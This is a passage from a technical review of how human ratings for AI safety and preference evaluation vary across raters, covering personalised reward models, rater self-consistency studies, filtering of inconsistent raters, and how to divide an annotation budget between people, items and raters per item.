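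This fits Saakyan and colleagues' small estimates for PRISM. Knowing someone's group is much less useful than having even a few of their ratings. After five ratings, the offset formula would remove about half of the expected squared error, compared with 1.8% for gender.

### Reward models with personal tastes

PEBS adjusts for severity and scale use, but it cannot represent one person preferring a response that another dislikes. Several newer reward models, including *LoRe*, are designed to capture these differences in taste with personal weights.

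Lee and colleagues estimate those weights from a small set of a user's past choices. Their method, VRF, also models the uncertainty about each user and gives uncertain predictions less influence during training. The table compares VRF with the ordinary reward model and three earlier personalised methods on PRISM.

| Method | Seen users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 60.0% | 60.2% |
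| VPL | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| LoRe | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| VRF | 62.1% | 61.6% |

Among the earlier methods, VPL and LoRe did worse than the ordinary model for new users, and PAL gained 0.6 points. VRF gained 2.1 points for seen users and 1.4 for new ones. For comparison, Raj gained about three points on PRISM by switching from a base model with half a billion parameters to one with seven billion.

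Two results suggest that some of VRF's improvement comes from better training of the shared parts rather than from knowing the users. When Lee and colleagues kept the personal weights but used the ordinary Bradley-Terry training objective, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the model with no personal weights. VRF's lead over PAL was also largest when each new user had supplied only one past choice, which is very little evidence of that user's taste.

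A direct test of whether a reward model has learned its raters is to score each person's choices with someone else's weights. Eldagla and colleagues did this with synthetic users whose preferences they had set, and accuracy was about 40 points higher with a user's own weights than with another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

In contrast, learning what PRISM's participants had in common helped considerably. In one data split, the shared part of Eldagla and colleagues' model predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the original reward model. Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance on PRISM.

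Partial pooling that is too strong can suppress real differences, but Eldagla and colleagues still found no benefit after removing their Community Alignment model's penalty on personal deviations. They also found none among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, so a shortage of data for each person does not seem to fully explain the lack of benefit.

They then planted a preference in PRISM's data by dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes for one feature. When the planted preference was strong, test accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for the method to detect a strong taste of this kind, but the method could still miss a taste that the model's representation of the text doesn't capture.

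Large published gains from personalization also need checking for errors in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted rejected responses as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen responses as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting this and discarding comparisons with no rejected response lowered LoRe's accuracy on new choices from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model's.

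## Studies of whether raters are consistent with themselves

Part of what PEBS learned about each person did not carry over to a new conversation. Any share of variance attributed to raters, including the 28% estimated for DICES, may likewise include temporary effects. Someone who flags more conversations than others may have stricter values, may have read the instructions differently, or may have been tired or upset that day, the kind of passing state that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about. A single round of ratings cannot distinguish these explanations.

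### What a second judgement adds

In the table of Ana, Ben and Cho's scores, the rater variance was 0.75. Suppose they score the same responses again a week later. A rater's score for one response in the first week and their score for a different response in the second share only the rater's lasting severity. If the covariance of such scores is 0.50, then 0.50 of the rater variance comes from lasting differences in severity, and the other 0.25 comes from differences specific to the day of scoring.

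A rater's two scores for the same response in different weeks also share the response's quality and any lasting taste the rater has for it. If their covariance is 3.90, lasting taste accounts for 3.90 − 3.00 − 0.50 = 0.40. The other 0.60 of the remainder is momentary.

The split affects the effective sample size. The earlier example of 40 raters with an ICC of 0.05 had a ceiling of 800 independent judgements. If half of that ICC comes from day-to-day variation, and each rater works on many days, the ceiling rises toward 1,600.

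Having raters judge the same item twice can't show whether they disagree with each other because of their values or because they read the instructions differently. A rater in the STAR campaign who thought fiction was exempt from the rule on stereotypes would probably still think so a week later. To find out, researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or reword it and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

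### People who answered the same question twice

In the largest study of repeated judgements, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 of the 1,410 participants. All 404 completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check, so they were probably more careful than most.

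People departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the scenario involved more trade-offs. The 20% figure is worse than it sounds because the "usual" answer is whichever one a person gave more often, so someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from it only 34% to 38% of the time.

Some of this inconsistency was more than random error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Carelessness alone would reduce agreement by the same amount however long the gap. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also reported shifting weights in an earlier dataset with ten daily sessions, but weights fitted to 60 choices will differ somewhat from day to day by chance.

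*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the data that developers use. Its participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). At that rate, a model of these ten people could predict at most about 80% of their choices.

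Raters repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, so the researchers tested the reward model only on strong preferences. With so few comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if all the comparisons were independent.

Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and reproduced 16 to 19 of 24 ratings exactly, depending on the kind of similarity.

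Comparing how well raters agree with themselves and with each other shows how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some of the same images again after five months. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, while different people's scores correlated at 0.67. About a third of the shortfall from perfect agreement between people therefore came from lasting differences, and the rest would have appeared if one person had rated the images twice. Correlations ignore how harsh raters are overall, so these figures reflect only which images people scored higher. I know of no equivalent figure for safety ratings of language models.

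### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026; also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) argues that developers should check whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so different wording can change it. The third kind is an error, such as misreading the scale.

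Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant gave the same response from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, not PRISM as a whole. The researchers used the type of content to assign categories, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude. The same words may also deserve a different score at another point in a conversation or beside a better alternative.

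### How PluriHarms works

Most of Ghafouri and colleagues' other results come from PluriHarms, in which 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. To create the prompts, a language model rewrote each of 5,692 seed prompts at 11 levels of harm, from innocent to clearly dangerous. An algorithm then picked 150 that covered many topics, with no more than two from any seed and most at middling levels of harm, where people were likely to disagree. Raters judged how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each prompt helpfully and accurately.

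The median participant took 65 minutes, and the researchers excluded eight people who failed attention checks. The rest gave obviously harmful test prompts an average rating of 92 and obviously harmless ones 7, which shows they were paying attention. But nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers couldn't distinguish a stable trait from a mood that lasted an hour.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. For three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Both prompts in one pair asked for help running a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one rater gave the two versions 100 and 0. However, the panel rated the first version 15 points higher on average. Either its wording alarmed most people or the two requests weren't quite equivalent, and neither would mean that an individual rater was inconsistent.

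### The inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio, which uses all the prompts on a topic. Three language models labelled the topics, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each topic with at least five prompts, the ratio is

variance of the person's ratings within the topic / expected variance of the same number of their ratings drawn at random

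A low ratio means that the person rates prompts on the same topic similarly. Dividing by the person's own variance prevents people from getting a high ratio just because they use the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the topic then makes no difference to how much the ratings vary. The average ratio was a little under 0.9.

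The ratio counts against raters who draw distinctions within a topic. A rater who scores every prompt purely by how dangerous it is, and would give identical scores next week, has a ratio of 1 if each topic covers the same range of danger. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 30 and every weapons prompt 90, regardless of what each prompt asks for, has a ratio of 0. The problem is worse in PluriHarms because its prompts vary in level of harm by design.

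Raters with low ratios also gave higher harm ratings overall (the correlation between the ratio and a person's mean rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but the way the ratio is calculated could produce much the same pattern even if every rater were consistent. Suppose half of the prompts belong to a harmful topic, and two raters each use a fixed threshold to give every prompt either 0 or 100. The strict rater gives 100 to everything in the topic and to half of the other prompts, for a ratio of 0. The lenient rater gives 100 to half of the topic and to nothing else, for a ratio of 1.33.

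### What filtering by the ratio changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out high-ratio raters raises the mean harm rating and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get the verdicts, they counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful" and repeatedly drew panels of five from all the raters, from the low-ratio half and from the high-ratio half.

Their appendix gives smaller numbers. Using only the low-ratio half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the high-ratio half flipped 11 verdicts. The headline figure seems to combine the two (28 verdicts, or 18.7%), although only the first describes the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

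The low-ratio half rated prompts 13.2 points higher than the high-ratio half, but removing the high-ratio half would raise the overall mean by only about half of that gap, or 6.6 points.

The paper doesn't compare its results with removing raters at random, which would also flip some verdicts. If the share of raters voting "harmful" were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, keeping a random 50 of the 100 raters would flip about six verdicts. With twice as many closely divided prompts, it would flip about 12. The 17 flips are probably more than chance would produce, but the 11 may not be. Chance is a bigger problem for an evaluator who hires a single panel of five, because with the same even spread two random panels would disagree on about 22% of prompts.

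A random control would still not account for severity. Low-ratio raters are stricter, so a panel of them will call more borderline prompts harmful regardless of consistency. A better control would remove raters who have low ratios but are as lenient as those the filter removes. If that changed just as many verdicts, the filter would only be selecting for strictness.

### Why screening people in advance would not help much

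Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to 2,216 ratios from 97 raters, with random effects for the rater and the topic. The shares below come from the published variances.

| Source of variation in the ratio | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.036 | 51% |
| Rater | 0.008 | 11% |
| Remainder | 0.026 | 37% |

The topic accounts for more than four times as much variance as the person. Thirteen demographic, behavioural and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios. The largest coefficient was for women, whose ratios were 0.04 higher than men's, and it was not significant at the 5% level. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the traits predicted equally little on PRISM, but they publish the estimates only for PluriHarms.

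Selecting raters by age, education or politics would therefore produce nearly the same mix of ratios. A trial task would work better, but it would have to be long. Under the partial-pooling formula, a person's ratio on one topic retains only 24% of its deviation from the average. An average over 23 topics retains 88%, but that is roughly as many topics as each rater covered in the whole study. The benefit would also be small, since removing the half of raters with the highest underlying ratios would lower the average by only about 0.07.

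The large share for topics may also reflect differences among the prompts more than people's unsettled opinions about them. A topic whose prompts range from innocent to dangerous will have a high ratio for everyone who notices the difference.

### The case for filtering

Some answers are wrong whatever a person's values. In one PRISM case, the model only repeated the user's message, and a participant scored this response 91 on one occasion and 50 on another. Reward models don't need to represent ratings like these as a point of view.

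Random answers also make real preferences look weaker. If 80% of attentive raters prefer response A, but a fifth of all answers are random, A wins only 74% of the time and the estimated reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. When random answers cluster on certain kinds of prompt, the gaps shrink more on those prompts, which can distort a reward model's weighting of what matters most to raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and then excluding or down-weighting people who contradict themselves. Repeating 5% of items would cost $250 on a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary raters. A person who agrees with themselves on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true self-agreement rate from about 58% to 92%.

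Annotators can also find their own mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed their own labels. Dropping the labels they no longer accepted raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 after peer review, though removing labels that peers reject is bound to increase it.

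### The case for preserving disagreement

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible variation, where the question is ambiguous or more than one answer is reasonable. A filter that cannot distinguish the two removes minority opinions along with mistakes. On a mostly White panel, a rule that removes people for disagreeing would remove the Black raters who called the lynching-tree reply in DICES unsafe.

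PluriHarms provides some evidence that individual differences are predictable. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's own ratings, its predictions for the other 50 prompts were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the panel's average ratings instead. That improvement would not be possible if the differences were pure noise. But much of it could come from each person's general tendency to score high or low, as it did with PEBS, and all 150 ratings came from the same sitting.

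In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of filtering, which includes the random control missing from Ghafouri and colleagues' study. They reanalysed the third phase of DICES, which began with 123 raters before its organisers removed 19 as unreliable. The team ranked all the raters by three common reliability measures, removed the lowest-ranked, and compared the results with those of removing raters at random. They did the same with a survey of 207 crowdworkers.

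Removing 2–4% of raters worked best. Beyond about 5%, filtering by any of the measures moved the average label away from the reliable raters' average, often because it removed people who sincerely disagreed. Filtering by CrowdTruth, one of these measures, soon did worse than removing nobody. The organisers had partly used disagreement to decide who was unreliable, which should have given measures based on disagreement an advantage. Filtering at the median inconsistency ratio removes half of raters, about ten times the share at which these filters started to do harm.

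Fleisig and colleagues also found that most of the unreliable raters had answer patterns like everyone else's. The ones who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. A rater who does this would get a perfect score on any test based on repeated items, so such tests need to include questions with obvious answers as well.

### Choosing between them

How to treat disagreement depends partly on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends treating it as noise when a question has a true answer, and as information when people have to draw on their own beliefs. Safety ratings often involve both kinds of question, such as the factual one of whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon and the subjective one of whether a joke is offensive.

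*NUTMEG* (2025) is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is while allowing groups of raters to have different true answers. In simulations, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values and were about as accurate for the minority group as for the majority. It works less well on items that few minority raters have judged, and it does not protect a lone dissenter who belongs to no recognised group from being scored as unreliable.

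Checking raters against their own repeated judgements avoids penalising those who disagree with the majority, but it can still be unfair to raters who get harder items. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when a person's two options were close in value, and among people whose choices seemed to depend on more of the patients' features. The second finding is ambiguous because random answers can also make someone appear to weigh many features. Comparing raters on the same repeated items would at least remove the difference in difficulty.

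Some changes of mind are improvements. A participant who starts out favouring the patient with more children, and decides after several sessions that this is unfair, will look unreliable in the data. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow this kind of change and ignore the effects of fatigue, but choices alone don't show whether a person reconsidered or was tired. Asking people to explain a changed answer would help, as long as they know why they changed it.

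## Simulations of how to divide a budget between raters and items

Filtering works on judgements that an evaluator has already paid for. Before that, the evaluator has to decide how to divide the work. A budget of 10,000 judgements could cover 10,000 items with one rater each, or 2,000 items with five. Separately, 50 people could give 200 judgements each, or 500 people could give 20. The two sides must match:

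items × raters per item = people × judgements per person

The same 50 people can supply one, five or fifty ratings of every item, so raising the number of raters per item doesn't by itself bring in more people. Most simulation research has studied only the split between items and raters per item.

### How the VET simulator works

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, introduced the simulator behind most of this work, the Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET). It compares two systems, A and B, that answer the same question as human raters, such as how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1. The better system is the one whose answers are closer to the human ones. One run has five steps:

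1. For each item, draw a mean and a standard deviation, for example 0.4 and 0.2.
2. Draw K human answers from a normal distribution with those values, and K answers for system A in the same way.
3. Shift the mean by a small random amount and draw K answers for system B.
4. Score how much closer A is than B to the human answers over all N items.
5. Mix the answers of A and B, deal them out again at random, and recalculate the score.

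The last step shows how large a difference chance produces when the systems are equally good. After many runs, the p-value is the proportion of these chance differences that exceed the differences from step 4. The simulation makes A the better system, so a good design should give a low p-value.

### More items or more raters per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to real datasets and varied the number of items (N) and answers per item (K). When they scored systems by mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean answer and the human mean, the best use of a fixed budget was often to collect as many as 100 answers per item. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between systems. When they only counted the items on which each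 system was closer to the human mean, adding items helped more than adding raters.

Depth helps with mean absolute error because it reduces the noise that obscures differences between systems. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, A's true mean matches the human mean, and B's is 0.1 too high. With five answers from each source, A's average differs from the human average by about 0.10 through chance alone, and B's differs by about 0.13. With 50 answers from each, the differences are about 0.03 and 0.10, so the gap between the systems grows from about 0.03 to 0.07.

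In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the simulation for categorical answers such as safe, unsure and unsafe. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the best number of raters per item at that budget. Accuracy compares majority verdicts, while total variation compares the full distribution of answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
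|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that about 1,000 well-allocated judgements can be enough. But 500 judgements with 80 raters per item cover only about six conversations. Such a small test can work in the simulation because B is a little worse on every item. A real model may fail only on certain kinds of request, and six conversations could easily include none of them. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of error, which they call an important gap, and have not checked the recommended designs on newly collected data. The recommendation also depends on the statistic. For total variation on DICES, the p-value was lowest with 80 raters per item,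 but the confidence interval was narrowest with seven.

Other research supports rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines how often two studies of the same systems rank them in the same order. Studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports labelling new items over repeating labels for some binary comparisons when the budget is large.

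These findings are compatible because the designs serve different purposes. Many raters per item help when an evaluator needs to know the distribution of opinion about each item. When the evaluator needs an average score or a majority label, rating a new item is usually more useful than getting another rating of an old one.

### Simulations in which every answer comes from a new person

The original VET simulator and the two studies that fitted it to data draw each answer independently. No simulated rater appears on two items, so no rater can be consistently harsh across a test. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on ratings per item and say the assumption would hold for a large pool in which each person rates at most one item. Their 1,000 items with 25 raters each would then require 25,000 people.

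These simulations give the same result whether 50 people or 5,000 supplied the answers, so they understate the value of adding people. They also overstate how much an evaluator can learn from a small panel, because they count one person's habit as new evidence each time it recurs.

To show how easily the two choices get mixed up, Korn and Welty compare 1,000 people who each try one meal at a restaurant with 20 people who all try the same 50 meals. The second plan has more raters per meal but 98% fewer people.

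Some earlier work did include workers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated experiments from multilevel models fitted to ratings from many workers. Three workers and 100 items were typically too few. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 required at least ten ratings of each of 100 items.

### Resampling real raters

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated normal distributions with real people's answers. In one version, they drew a panel from the DICES raters and used it for every conversation, so a rater's severity carried over from one conversation to the next. In another, they drew new raters for each conversation, which removed this link between conversations. System A was another sample of real answers, and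 system B was a similar sample with some answers replaced at random.

The next table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference when 20% of B's answers were random.

| Measure | New raters for each conversation | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Items on which A was closer | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

With the same raters throughout, seven of the eight measures needed a larger budget, and three did not reach significance even at 50,000 judgements. When 30% of B's answers were random, the best number of raters for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, the largest number tested.

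The Stanford toxicity data come from groups of people who each rated a batch of 20 comments. When 30% of answers were random, keeping those groups together raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. But the researchers tried only nine budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Systems A and B are panels of people, so they include severe and lenient members that a real classifier would not have. The toxicity data have only five raters per comment, so drawing 20 answers mostly repeats the same five opinions. On DICES, everyone in a panel judges every conversation, so adding raters per item always adds people too, and the simulation cannot show what would happen if more people each judged fewer conversations.

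### Dividing 10,000 judgements three ways

The crossed variance formula can separate the two choices. Suppose raters account for 18% of the variance in unsafe verdicts, items for 20% and the remainder for 62%, roughly as in DICES. For 50 people who give 200 judgements each, with five raters per item, the variance of the mean is

(200 × 0.18 + 5 × 0.20 + 0.62) / 10,000 = 0.00376

The inverse, 266, is the effective sample size. The last column of the table shows what an analyst would calculate by assuming that every answer came from a new person, as in the first simulations.

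| People × judgements each | Items × raters per item | Effective sample size | If every answer came from a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 200 | 2,000 × 5 | 266 | 5,556 |
| 50 × 200 | 10,000 × 1 | 272 | 10,000 |
| 500 × 20 | 2,000 × 5 | 1,916 | 5,556 |

Covering five times as many items raises the effective sample size by only 2%, while recruiting ten times as many people raises it sevenfold. For a model with 33% unsafe responses, the 95% margin of error falls from 5.7 percentage points to 5.6 with more items and to 2.1 with more people. An analyst who assumed the answers were independent would instead spend the money on items.

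The balance depends on the variance components. If raters accounted for only 0.1% of the variance, the first plan would have an effective sample size of about 5,000, and more raters would add little.

### Three raters and eight systems

When the same raters judge every system, their severity cancels out of the comparisons between systems. The rater effect that matters is then the interaction of rater and system, which is how much raters disagree about the differences between systems. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three raters scored eight models on 290 sentences. A conventional test, which treats the sentences as the sample, found significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs of models, while a test that treats the raters as the sample found none.

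The raters disagreed partly because of taste. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and made no clear difference to the third's. How well the models that produced more emojis did therefore depended on who judged them, and adding more sentences could not change that dependence.

The study measures the reliability of the ranking with a coefficient, G, that runs from 0 to 1:

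G = S / (S + SR / raters + SI / items + remainder / (raters × items))

S is the variance between systems, SR the interaction of system and rater, and SI the interaction of system and item. With three raters, G is 0.34, and unlimited sentences would raise it only to about 0.35. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would take 27 raters.

That figure assumes that all 27 people rate every sentence, which would take 62,640 judgements. Based on variance components estimated from the published figures, about 36 people could reach 0.8 with the original 6,960 judgements if each rated 24 of the sentences for all eight systems. Dividing the work among more people would cut the number of judgements by almost 90%.

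Both estimates are optimistic because they treat the spread among the eight average scores as true differences between the models. The raters' disagreements about the models would alone be expected to produce an even larger spread. Ranking the models takes more raters if the true differences are smaller than the observed ones, and is impossible if the models are equally good.

### Design rules and their costs

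The clearest rule is to cap the workload per person, because each further judgement from the same person adds less information. In Anthropic's red-team campaign, stopping the 50 busiest testers at 120 attempts each would have removed about 25,000 of the 38,961 attempts. With an ICC of 0.05 and the most efficient weights, those 25,000 attempts added the equivalent of about 110 independent ones. A cap is less suitable when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, since the most active attacker may also be the most inventive. Organisers could let such people continue but leave their extra attempts out of the success rate.

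The right cap depends on what it costs to train someone. For a given total cost, the variance is smallest when the number of judgements per person is

√(training cost / cost per judgement × other variance / rater variance)

Other variance is the remainder plus the item variance times the number of raters per item. Suppose training costs $25 per person and a judgement costs $0.50. With the components above and five raters per item, the best workload is √(50 × 1.62 / 0.18) = 21 judgements per person. The plan with 50 people would cost $6,250. The same money would pay for 176 people with 21 judgements each. That would give only about 3,700 judgements, but the effective sample size would be about 685 instead of 266. If the task needs experts who cost $500 each to train, the best workload rises to 95.

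Evaluators should also give raters overlapping sets of items, so that they can tell a severe rater from a harmful set of items. Drawing five raters at random for each item is enough to connect a large panel. In the plan with 500 people, each person would share items with about 80 others. This overlap lowers the effective sample size by 15%, from 2,262 with one rater per item to 1,916.

The best way to compare systems is to have every rater judge all of them, in random order and without knowing which is which. If that is impractical, evaluators should assign systems to raters at random, which prevents bias but leaves noise. If 25 people judge one system and another 25 judge a second, equally safe system, differences in rater severity alone would make the two unsafe rates differ by more than 5.6 percentage points about a third of the time.

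Clustered intervals require rater identifiers, which evaluators should keep as random codes stored separately from names and payment records. The codes still carry a privacy risk, because hundreds of one rater's judgements on sensitive topics, combined with age, ethnicity and region, may reveal who the rater is. Publishers can reduce the risk by releasing only broad demographic categories, or none. If they cannot release the codes, they can calculate the clustered intervals themselves and publish those.

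A report should give the number of people next to the number of judgements, the median and largest workloads, and an interval clustered by person. For example, the first plan in the table might be reported as "33% unsafe (95% interval 27% to 39%), from 10,000 judgements by 50 people, 200 each." If the items stand for a wider set, the interval should also allow for clustering by item. Publishing the variance components would help the next team plan its study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* notes that papers rarely report how much workers vary, so other researchers have to guess.

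Smaller workloads make individual raters harder to study. With the components above, partial pooling keeps 98% of a person's estimated severity after 200 judgements and 81% after 20. The drop is larger for taste, from 93% to 56% in the earlier example of preferences for length. To study individuals as well as the average, an evaluator could give a small random subset of raters longer assignments and weight each of their judgements less when calculating the average.
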